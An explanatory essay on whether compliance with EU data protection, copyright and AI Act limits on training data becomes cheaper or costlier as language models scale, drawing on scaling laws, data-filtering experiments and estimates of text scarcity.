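# Do legal limits on AI training data get cheaper or costlier as models scale?

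## What the law asks of training data, and how its cost is measured

Large language models learn from text that people wrote, and much of it belongs to someone or describes someone. Data protection law governs the use of information about identifiable people, and copyright law governs the copying of works. Both can limit what a developer trains a model on and how much the model may learn from any one person, and both can require the developer to remove material afterwards. Complying has a cost, because the model may be weaker or the developer may have to spend more to make it equally good. It is not obvious whether that cost shrinks or grows as models get larger. The answer affects how far such laws can influence the most advanced systems and which companies can afford to comply.

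The main examples come from European Union law, which makes data minimisation, erasure and respect for copyright legal duties. Private training is a technique usually discussed alongside these duties. None of the provisions below requires it, though a regulator may give a developer credit for using it.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large collection of text, mostly from the web. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset, such as example conversations or medical notes, to fit it to a task or a style of behaviour.

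Personal data and copyrighted works can enter training data in both pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining they arrive in bulk, and the developer rarely knows whose they are. Fine-tuning data more often comes from a source the developer can name, such as its own customers.

### Four limits on training data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; European Union, 2016) binds the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Under the duty of data minimisation in Article 5(1)(c), personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Article 5(2) requires the controller to show compliance. The article sets no numerical limit, such as a cap on tokens or people, so the cost of the duty depends heavily on how regulators interpret "necessary". The privacy laws of California and Brazil contain similar duties.

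Developers can minimise data by removing whole records or by keeping less information in each one, for instance by dropping a field or replacing an exact age with a range. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *SoK*, a review of minimisation techniques in machine learning. Biega and Finck (2021) make much the same distinction, between the quantity and the quality of data, in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*. With web text, a developer can delete a page, which leaves fewer tokens, or mask the names on it, which leaves nearly as many tokens but makes each slightly poorer in quality.

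A developer also needs one of the six legal bases for processing personal data listed in Article 6(1) of the GDPR. Consent is hard to obtain from the millions of people whose words appear on scraped web pages, so the natural candidate is Article 6(1)(f). It permits processing that is necessary for a "legitimate interest", unless the interests or fundamental rights of the people concerned override it. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to confirm this basis for AI training. However, under Article 21 a person can object for reasons relating to their particular situation, and the controller must then stop using that person's data unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds to continue.

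Private training means training with differential privacy (DP), a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one unit of data can change the trained model. If a developer trains once with a given person's text and once without it, the probability of any result may differ by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure in most practical versions. ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. An ε of 0.1 permits a factor of about 1.1, and an ε of 1 permits a factor of about 2.7. The privacy unit can be a person, or it can be a document or a single sequence of text, which protects much less. Developers obtain the guarantee by capping the influence of each unit and adding random noise during training, and the noise makes the model worse.

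The GDPR's provisions on minimisation, design and erasure do not mention differential privacy, and neither do the copyright and AI Act articles described below. The most relevant provision is Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to put principles such as minimisation into practice. Its one example is pseudonymisation, the replacement of names and other identifiers. A regulator could accept differential privacy as an appropriate measure, but Staab and colleagues find that practitioners remain unsure whether techniques of this kind satisfy the duty. They have good reason for doubt, because the developer usually collects and stores everybody's data in full and adds noise only during training. This protects people against someone who probes the finished model, but it does not limit collection.

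Article 25 also requires the controller to take into account the state of the art and the cost of implementation, so the effect of scale on cost can affect what the law requires. If private training became cheap for the largest models, their developers would find it harder to argue that it was not an appropriate measure.

Article 17 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right to erasure. It applies, among other cases, when the data are no longer necessary for their purpose, when the person withdraws consent or objects successfully, and when the processing was unlawful. Exceptions include freedom of expression, legal claims, and research that erasure would seriously impair. Article 12(3) gives the controller one month to report what it has done about a request, and two more if requests are complex or numerous.

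Deleting a record from a dataset is easy, but removing its effect on a trained model is harder. Exact unlearning produces the model that would have resulted without the data, and the simplest way to do it is to retrain from scratch. Approximate unlearning edits the existing model to behave as if it had never learned from the data. According to Biega and Finck, one of the main obstacles to minimisation is that there is no practical way to remove personal data from trained models without considerable expense and environmental impact. Whether Article 17 applies to the model at all depends on whether a model itself holds personal data, which is disputed.

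EU copyright law, by contrast, relies on opt-outs. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Under Article 4(3), this permission does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the work "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". This opt-out is often placed in a robots.txt file, which tells automated crawlers which parts of a website to avoid. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* observes that the arrangement creates a derivative market. A developer who meets an opt-out can leave the text out or pay for a licence. A more cautious developer trains only on openly licensed text, which is in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose.

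The EU's AI Act adds two duties for providers of general-purpose models, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53* (version consolidated to 27 July 2026). Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting opt-outs. Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a summary of the content used for training. Both duties still apply if a provider releases its model as open source.

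The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. Providers must disclose whether they trained on data from their own users and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by volume of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

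The two AI Act duties work indirectly, by making it easier for rights holders to discover and pursue a breach. Neither caps the amount of text a developer may use. The summaries will be of little help in measuring the burden opt-outs place on developers, because providers report the size of their text data in one of three bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

### A formula for loss

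Estimating the cost of a limit requires a way to predict how good a model would have been without it. Researchers use scaling laws for this. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data and its compute. Loss is the model's average prediction error on text, so lower is better. The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced a model named Chinchilla and drew on more than 400 training runs:

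L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model, because natural text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The two penalties add up to the reducible loss, R, which more scale could still remove. Training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade one penalty against the other.

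The paper's constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They describe one laboratory's models and text in 2022 and serve today as an illustration.

The constants published in 2022 need correcting even if they are cited only as history. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and refitted the formula, obtaining E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The 2022 team confirmed that the original fitting software had stopped too early. Rounding the originally fitted β from 0.2849 to 0.28 also inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The old constants give an optimal ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the refit gives about 20, the ratio Chinchilla's makers used.

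The cost of legal limits depends on how fast reducible loss falls as compute grows. If a developer always splits its compute optimally between N and D, both penalties shrink in proportion to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β). That exponent is about −0.15 with the 2022 constants, about −0.18 with the 2024 refit, and about −0.20 with a further refit in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), where α is near 0.35 and β near 0.46. Progress is slow in all three cases. At −0.15, ten times the compute removes 29% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about a hundred times the compute.

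### Three measures of cost

The simplest measure is the loss gap, the difference in loss between two models of the same size trained with the same compute, one under the restriction and one without it. A gap of 0.02 means that the restricted model gives the correct next token about 2% less probability on average. That difference may be negligible for many uses, but an average can hide a large deficit on the subjects the missing text covered. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) also cautions that loss can be an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks.

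The compute multiplier is a more practical measure. It is how many times as much compute the restricted model needs to match the unrestricted one. The financial cost includes that extra compute at the going price, plus licence fees, engineering and legal work.

These measures can disagree about whether a limit is getting cheaper, and a small calculation shows how. Let the reducible loss of an unrestricted model fall as compute to the power −0.15, so that R = kC^(−0.15), where C is compute and k a constant. Let a restriction add 0.02 to the loss at every scale. To match the unrestricted model, the restricted one needs a larger amount of compute, C′, such that kC′^(−0.15) + 0.02 = R. Dividing through by R and rearranging gives the multiplier:

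C′/C = (1 − 0.02/R)^(−1/0.15)

| Reducible loss R | Compute, relative to the first row | Multiplier if the gap stays at 0.02 | Multiplier if the gap stays at 4% of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | about 450 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | about 46,000 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | about 4.6 million | 30 | 1.3 |

A constant gap in loss thus takes a growing multiple of compute to close, because large models have little reducible loss (R) left and each further hundredth requires a great deal of compute to remove. If the gap is 0.02, no amount of compute lets the restricted model catch up once R has fallen to 0.02. On the 2022 constants, reaching R = 0.5 takes roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP and reaching R = 0.1 takes a little over 10^26. Chinchilla, trained with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, has R = 0.23, so a restricted model with a gap of 0.02 would need about 1.8 times the compute to match it. The 2024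 refit puts Chinchilla at R = 0.16 and the multiplier at about 2.2.

The loss gap and the multiplier can move in opposite directions. If the gap halves from 0.02 to 0.01 while R falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the multiplier rises from 1.3 to 2.0. One researcher could report that the restriction's effect had halved and another that it had grown much larger, and both would have measured correctly. The multiplier holds steady only if the gap shrinks in proportion to R, as in the table's last column, and falls only if the gap shrinks by a larger proportion than R.

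The cost in dollars can move differently from both of these measures. Suppose the compute multiplier falls from 1.3 to 1.1 while the price of the unrestricted run rises from $1 million to $1 billion. The extra compute bill then rises from $300,000 to $100 million. A flat licence fee of $10 million stays the same in dollars but falls from ten times the price of the small run to 1% of the price of the large one.

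The pattern a law produces depends on which part of the formula the restriction changes. Suppose masking names makes every token worth nine-tenths of a normal one. The developer can compensate by training on a ninth more text, and the multiplier stays at 1.11 however large the model is. If the permitted text instead differs in kind from the text people will use the model on, the restriction may act like a higher E, which produces the constant gap in the example. A hard limit on the supply of text is worse. With the unrounded 2022 constants, a developer limited to 1 trillion tokens, each used once, cannot reduce the reducible loss below about 0.16, however many parameters the model has.

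Other researchers calculate multipliers similarly when they compare training methods. Kallusky, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *SNOO*, use a more general formula that lets the two loss curves differ in slope as well as height. They report compute factors because a fixed gain matters more at large compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) draws straight lines between the losses measured at successive budgets instead of fitting a curve, so it doesn't need to estimate E as long as the comparison stays within the range of the runs.

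Experiments confirm that a multiplier measured at one scale need not hold at another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the multiplier as a function of compute. It compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM, in models of up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. For a Transformer without the improvements made after 2017, the multiplier stayed nearly constant. The paper does not study legal limits, but the comparison has the same form, so a legal limit's multiplier could also change with scale or stay nearly constant. The paper also found that multiplying the separate gains from several improvements predicted a combined factor of 21.7, while the measured factor was 7.9. Multiplying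 the figure for minimisation by the figure for opt-outs may therefore overstate their combined effect.

Predictions for models much larger than any in the experiment are very uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for alternative fits of the same formula that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the largest run's compute, those fits differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. A multiplier of 1.3 or 4.4 is small by comparison. Some of the error should cancel when one team trains restricted and unrestricted models side by side, since the two curves then share many flaws. The shape of the gap is harder to determine. At R = 0.5, a constant gap of 0.02 and a gap of 4% of R give the same measurement, so a developer needs runs across a wide range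 of compute to distinguish them.

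## The case that the cost falls as models grow

There are three reasons to expect legal limits to burden larger models less. Much compliance work costs about the same regardless of model size. The price of reaching any given level of capability is falling fast, so if the limits multiply the compute needed by a constant factor, the extra compute should cost less each year. And in experiments, removing a chosen kind of material from training data works better at larger scale.

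### Fixed costs

To comply, a developer has to find the restricted material in its training text, pay lawyers to decide what counts as restricted, and document the result for regulators or auditors. Little of this work depends on how many parameters the model has.

Filtering training data with a classifier of a fixed size takes a smaller share of compute as the model being trained grows. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text using a classifier, a small model that labels each token as medical or not. The final classifier consists of two networks of 224 million parameters each, one running forwards through the text and one backwards. Running a network over a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, while training on it takes about 6. Labelling the text for the study's largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, therefore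 takes about 8% as much compute as training that model. For a model 100 times larger, the share is under 0.1%, however much text the developer uses. By the same estimate, training the classifier takes about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, which is an eighth of the compute used to train the 1.8-billion-parameter model but only a two-millionth of a run of 10^26 FLOP.

Legal and audit bills should also shrink relative to training budgets, which are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, shows frontier training costs growing 3.5-fold a year. A developer might spend $10 million on legal work and audits for a $100 million training run. If that compliance bill stayed the same while training costs grew at 3.5-fold a year, it would fall from 10% of the training cost to about 0.2% in three years. For the biggest companies, such a bill is already trivial.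 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The $10 million is only an illustration, since public figures for these legal and audit costs are hard to find. Some costs rise as the developer grows. The AI Act's maximum fines increase with turnover, people will probably send more objections and erasure requests to a company with more users, and a rights holder can ask a richer company for a higher licence fee.

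More importantly, the argument covers only the work of finding and removing material. If the model is worse without that material, the developer has to make up the difference with extra compute. That cost grows in proportion to the training budget, so it does not become a smaller share of a larger budget.

### Falling prices

Even a proportional cost can become affordable if the underlying price falls. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. It fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did it for 0.04 cents a question.

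These are prices for running a finished model, but a compute multiplier applies to training, so the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability is more relevant. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that this compute falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Epoch AI's dashboard also shows chip performance per dollar rising 49% a year. Together, the two central figures imply that the cost of training a model to a fixed capability falls about 15-fold a year.

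On those figures, a developer with a multiplier of 1.3 would pay an extra $30 million on a $100 million run today. Reaching the same capability would cost an extra $2 million a year later and about $135,000 a year after that. At the slow end of the range, the extra cost would still fall to about $10 million after one year and $3.4 million after two. A legal limit with a modest, constant multiplier would therefore not keep a given capability out of reach for long.

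The rate at which prices are falling is less certain. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also measured the cost of reaching benchmark scores and found that it fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a quality-adjusted index from the posted prices of 3,208 models, and it only roughly halved each year. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use so many more tokens. According to Roodman and Bye, the decline in the price of a given score also slows, from a rate of 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

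The argument is also weaker for frontier developers, because falling prices mainly help companies that are content to reproduce last year's capability. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the best available models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of a fixed level of performance fell. If training costs rise 3.5-fold, the developer that paid an extra $30 million this year will pay an extra $105 million on next year's model.

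The multiplier may be more useful to a frontier developer when expressed as a delay. Frontier training compute has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer with a multiplier of 1.3 is about two months behind an unrestricted rival, and one with a multiplier of 4.4 is about eleven months behind. A two-month delay is tolerable for many purposes, though perhaps not in a close race.

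All of this assumes that the multiplier stays constant, which it may not. Epoch AI suggests that better data, including filtered and synthetic text, may account for most of the fall in the compute needed for a given capability. A developer with less choice of data might then miss part of that fall, and its multiplier would grow. The effect could be small, because models generate much of the improved data and legal limits on scraped text may not apply to it.

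### Removing a subject from the training data

The remaining argument rests mainly on Rathi and Radford's experiments. Rathi and Radford wanted to know whether filtering could keep a model from learning dangerous things. Their models were too small to have much dangerous knowledge, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology and everything else. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and increased the amount of text in step with model size.

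To label data for the classifier, they used a tool that breaks a larger model's internal activity into interpretable features, and picked out 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This let them mark a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" rather than just its last word.

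They compared two kinds of filtering. Document filtering drops an entire page if the classifier labels it medical. Token filtering keeps the page and acts only on its medical words and phrases. In the milder version of token filtering, called loss masking, the model still receives the medical tokens as context but does not learn to predict them. In the stricter version, called removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never receives it.

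The case for filtering tokens instead of whole documents is that medical and non-medical text often appear on the same page. The document classifier marked 18% of pages as medical, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical by the researchers' labels. About 77% of all pages contained at least one medical token. Document filtering therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still leaves medical text behind.

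Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000× with token removal and about 30× with document filtering. Both figures grew with model size.

Filtered models improved more slowly on medicine as they grew, so regaining full medical ability from filtered text alone would require multiplying compute by even more than the slowdown factor.

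Filtering did little harm to performance on subjects other than medicine. Rathi and Radford varied how much text they filtered in models of 521 million parameters. At the same loss on medicine, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology than document filtering did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable drop on questions outside biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology. Stricter thresholds, which removed more text, reduced performance somewhat in all subjects.

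In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that the damage from filtering was even more confined to the removed domain in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The damage on viral proteins grew with model size, while loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008 at any size. They also cite work showing that damage in the removed domain grows with size in language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

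But neither result shows that the damage to retained subjects shrinks with scale. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) offer a more direct check for language models. They too removed medicine from FineWeb-Edu, as a baseline for a different technique, and compared the filtered models with unfiltered ones of the same size. In the table, positive numbers mean filtering made the model worse.

| Parameters | General text: document filter | General text: token filter | Biology questions: document filter | Biology questions: token filter |
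|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.49 | +0.80 |
| 224 million | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.30 | +0.61 |
| 521 million | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.72 |
| 1,030 million | −0.02 | +0.06 | +0.44 | +1.01 |

The document filter removed 20% of tokens. The token filter removed 15%, except at the largest model size, where it removed 20%, so the last row does not continue the trend. Token filtering also suppressed medicine more thoroughly, which partly explains why it weakened biology more.

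Document filtering made the models slightly better on general text, probably because they were trained on more of it with the same compute. This is good evidence that a subject can be removed with almost no harm to performance elsewhere, but the result depends on having other text to replace what was removed. A developer that has already used most of the available text has little left to substitute, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that when compute is sufficient and data is scarce, models do best with no quality filtering.

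The token filter's gap on general text is small, but it does not shrink between 113 and 521 million parameters. Even a constant gap means that the multiplier rises with model size. The 2024 refit of the Chinchilla formula, which describes different text, converts a gap of 0.02 at the smallest size to a multiplier of about 1.1, and a gap of 0.03 at 521 million parameters to about 1.2. The trend is only suggestive because these differences are so small, but it does not indicate that the cost falls.

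### From medicine to personal data

A 7,000× slowdown measures how thoroughly the developer removed a capability. It is neither the cost of compliance nor evidence that this cost is low. The developer's cost is the damage to the model's other capabilities, plus the value of the removed capability if the developer wanted it.

For some material that value is close to zero. Few developers need a model that can recite a private person's home address, so removing such data thoroughly is a benefit if the rest of the model is unharmed. But if medical publishers withheld their journals from a developer who wanted a model to answer medical questions, a slowdown that grows with scale would be a problem. Maiwald and colleagues explain that the gap widens because unfiltered models improve faster on the removed domain as they grow. When predicting the effects of mutations, their filtered models gained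 only 36% as much from larger size as unfiltered models did on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. These experiments therefore support the view that limits become less of a burden with scale when the developer doesn't want the removed material, and more of one when it does.

Personal data is also spread across more subjects than medical content. Medicine has its own vocabulary and many pages devoted to it, while names and biographical details turn up in news, history, court judgments, scientific papers and forum posts. Dropping every page that mentions an identifiable person would remove a large part of the web, so token filtering is more promising. But the medical experiments don't show how much masking tokens in every subject at once would reduce a model's performance. Names often help a model follow who did what in a passage, and replacing them with placeholders removes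 that help.

Loss masking would preserve the context, but it fits the law less well than removal does. The developer would still feed the personal data through the model during training, and data minimisation applies to processing as well as to what the model learns. Removal, however, would probably do more damage to the surrounding text.

Classifier errors may also matter more when filtering personal information than when filtering medical text. Rathi and Radford's best classifier differed from their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, but the filter still worked because a model needs a great deal of text to learn medicine. A single missed page may be enough to reveal something about a person. The classifier would also have to identify people from combinations of details, such as a job title and a village, when no single word identifies them. A developer can lower the threshold to catch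 more, but the filter then removes more harmless text as well. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefits of scale might reverse in much larger models, which could learn from the few examples the filter misses.

Token filtering helps little with copyright opt-outs. A rights holder typically reserves a whole work or website, so the developer has to leave out the entire document, including any parts that would have been useful for training.

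## The case that the cost rises as models grow

Filtering out medical text did almost no harm to general performance when the developer had other text to replace it. The main reason to expect legal limits to do more harm as models grow is that developers of the largest models may run out of replacements. Training compute is growing much faster than the supply of human writing, and once text is the scarcer input, excluding each token should do more harm. Larger models also memorise more of their training data, so the same text could bring their developers more legal trouble.

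### Compute is growing faster than text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) write in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold each year. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate counts only text good enough to train on and allows for using some of it more than once. They expected developers to be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

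They estimate that the stock is enough for a compute-optimal run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, a hundredth of that. If frontier runs grow fivefold a year, they would reach the estimated limit in just under three years. Many developers will run short sooner because they train smaller models on more text than is compute-optimal, so that the finished models are cheaper to run.

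A legal limit on training data makes the data shortage arrive sooner. In compute-optimal training, parameters and tokens grow in proportion, so compute grows with the square of the number of tokens. If a law removed half the available data, the largest compute-optimal run would use a quarter as much compute, and the shortage would arrive about ten months earlier.

The 2024 refit of the Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of what happens next. Suppose one developer may use 300 trillion tokens and another only 150 trillion of the same quality. Both use each token at most once, so the restricted developer can make up for missing text only by adding parameters. With the refit's unrounded constants, the multipliers are:

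| Compute of the unrestricted run (FLOP) | Compute multiplier for the developer with half the text |
|---|---|
| 10^28 | 1.0 |
| 10^29 | 2.0 |
| 10^30 | over 100 |
| 2 × 10^30 | no amount of compute is enough |

At 10^28 FLOP, the limit requires no extra compute, because neither developer needs more than about 150 trillion tokens. At 10^30 FLOP, the extra compute needed is prohibitive. This is the strongest form of the view, but its weakness is that the loss gap in the example never exceeds about 0.003, which few users would notice. The compute multiplier becomes so large because extra parameters are by then a very poor substitute for text for both developers. Villalobos and colleagues found a similar limit in a simple model of their own, in which growing an AI model on a fixed 300 trillion tokens gave gains worth up to about two orders of magnitude of compute and then levelled off.

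The example also extends the formula far beyond the runs used to fit it and excludes reusing text, the most common response to a shortage.

### Training on the same text again

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes how a developer with a fixed stock of text can still use more compute on extra passes over the text, a larger model or stronger regularisation. Regularisation techniques discourage a model from fitting the quirks of its training data.

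*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that, for a fixed compute budget, repeating the training data for up to four epochs gave almost the same loss as training on unique text. With more repetition, returns diminished until extra compute added nothing. The paper's scaling law replaces the number of training tokens with a smaller "effective" number. The first repeat counts for nearly as much as new text, later repeats count for less and less, and the effective total levels off at a fixed multiple of the unique text.

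That law cannot represent a model that gets worse with repetition. In practice models do get worse, because they overfit: they become better at predicting the passages in their training data and worse at predicting new ones. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs, and added a separate penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest version the penalty is

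P × (epochs − 1) × N/U

where N is the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens and P a fitted constant. For a given stock of text, the penalty for each extra epoch therefore grows with the size of the model.

They tested the idea by training the model that each formula predicted would be best. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, that was a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs under the 2023 law, and one with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs under the new law. The larger model did better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.7 against 19.3. So large models can still be worth training when text is scarce, but they can usefully repeat that text fewer times.

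Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repetition more directly in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* by comparing each run on repeated text with runs on fresh text. In the second epoch, a token was worth 87% to 102% as much as a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five epochs when the training budget was up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. When the stock of text was fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

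They also found that a fixed amount of training data limits how large a model is worth training. With 500 million unique tokens, their fit predicts the lowest loss for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. Within the range they tested, using more compute for either parameters or epochs raised the predicted loss.

Their formula shows how the same exclusion can raise a model's loss by more when the developer already planned to repeat its data. Suppose a developer has a budget of 20 training tokens per parameter, and a law removes half its text, so it has to repeat the rest twice as often. If it had planned to use each token once, the change adds less than 0.002 bits per byte to the loss, measured here per byte of text instead of per token. That is too little for the experiment to detect. If it had planned four epochs and now needs eight, the change adds about 0.05 bits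 per byte, roughly 30 times as much.

All this depends on a fixed stock of text. When Chai and Xiong let the unique text grow in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs hardly changed. A law that removes a constant share of a growing supply therefore need not become more costly. The cost starts to rise when a developer has collected nearly everything it is allowed to use. For general English text that point may be a few years away, but Lovelace and colleagues note that the shortage is already worse in mathematics, code and languages with little written material. An opt-out by a large publisher in a small European language could matter well before text runs short across the web as a whole.

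Some of the remaining text may also be less useful to large models than it appears. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared how a model's parameters change when it trains on a page and on a translation of that page. The two changes had little in common in weak models but were similar in more capable ones, which suggests that a translation acts more like a repeat of the original page as models become more capable.

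Kazdan and colleagues then trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on limited pools of documents. The smaller models did about as well as they would have with unlimited text, but the loss in performance rose quickly for the larger ones. A developer that tested a legal limit only on small models could therefore underestimate how much it would harm larger ones. However, the experiment used exact repeats to stand in for translations and paraphrases, so it shows the worst case.

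Developers can also make new text from existing text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) treats paraphrases and text generated by other models much like repeated tokens, as partial substitutes for fresh data. Kazdan and colleagues found that near-duplicates became unexpectedly common in a synthetic collection of rewritten web pages at one-tenth the corpus size at which this happened in ordinary web text. The finding may not apply to all synthetic data.

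The best evidence against a severe shortage comes from Kim and colleagues, who asked how good a model could become on 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. Standard methods soon overfitted. They then used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which limits overfitting by keeping parameters small, and combined the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result. Compressing eight models into one that was one-eighth of their total size kept 83% of the benefit from combining them. Lovelace and colleagues likewise found that strong weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

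If the factor of 5.17 held at the frontier, a developer that lost 80% of its text could still match one that used standard methods on all of it. Kim and colleagues predict that the gain persists with more text, but going from 200 million tokens to 300 trillion is a large extrapolation. Unrestricted rivals can use the same methods, so restricted developers may not close the gap.

### Text that developers now discard

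Developers throw away most of the web text they collect, because low-quality pages tend to make a model worse when compute is limited. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, by Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, presents evidence that much of this text becomes useful with enough compute. The researchers trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random subsets of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a 240-trillion-token web crawl. On the smallest subset, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions.

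| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without heavy repetition | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these and similar tests | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages, minus duplicates, that a classifier rates as high quality | 2.1% |

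The researchers trained for many epochs where that helped, and scored each model by its average loss on three cleaner collections of text. At 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text gave worse results than the first four of the five filtered versions and seemed unlikely ever to catch up. From about 330 million parameters, it gave better results than all five once the models had trained for long enough. The strictest filter had left only about 14 million tokens, which might have explained its worse results, but the unfiltered text still did better when the researchers repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of equally filtered text.

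Even deliberately bad text helped when the researchers added web pages with the words in random order. Models with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most mixtures containing these pages than without them. Shuffled pages still contain information, such as the fact that "France" and "Paris" often occur together. The researchers suggest that a large enough model can process bad data in components that do not interfere with the rest of the model, while a small model lacks the capacity. They still expect enough false statements to do harm.

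With larger pools of text, models needed far more training before unfiltered text beat RefinedWeb, a filtered dataset. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook one trained on RefinedWeb after about one epoch on 670 million tokens, three on 2 billion and ten on 10 billion. Extending this pattern to the full crawl, the researchers projected that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest runs they cite, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and would take nearly five years to reach if compute grew fivefold each year.

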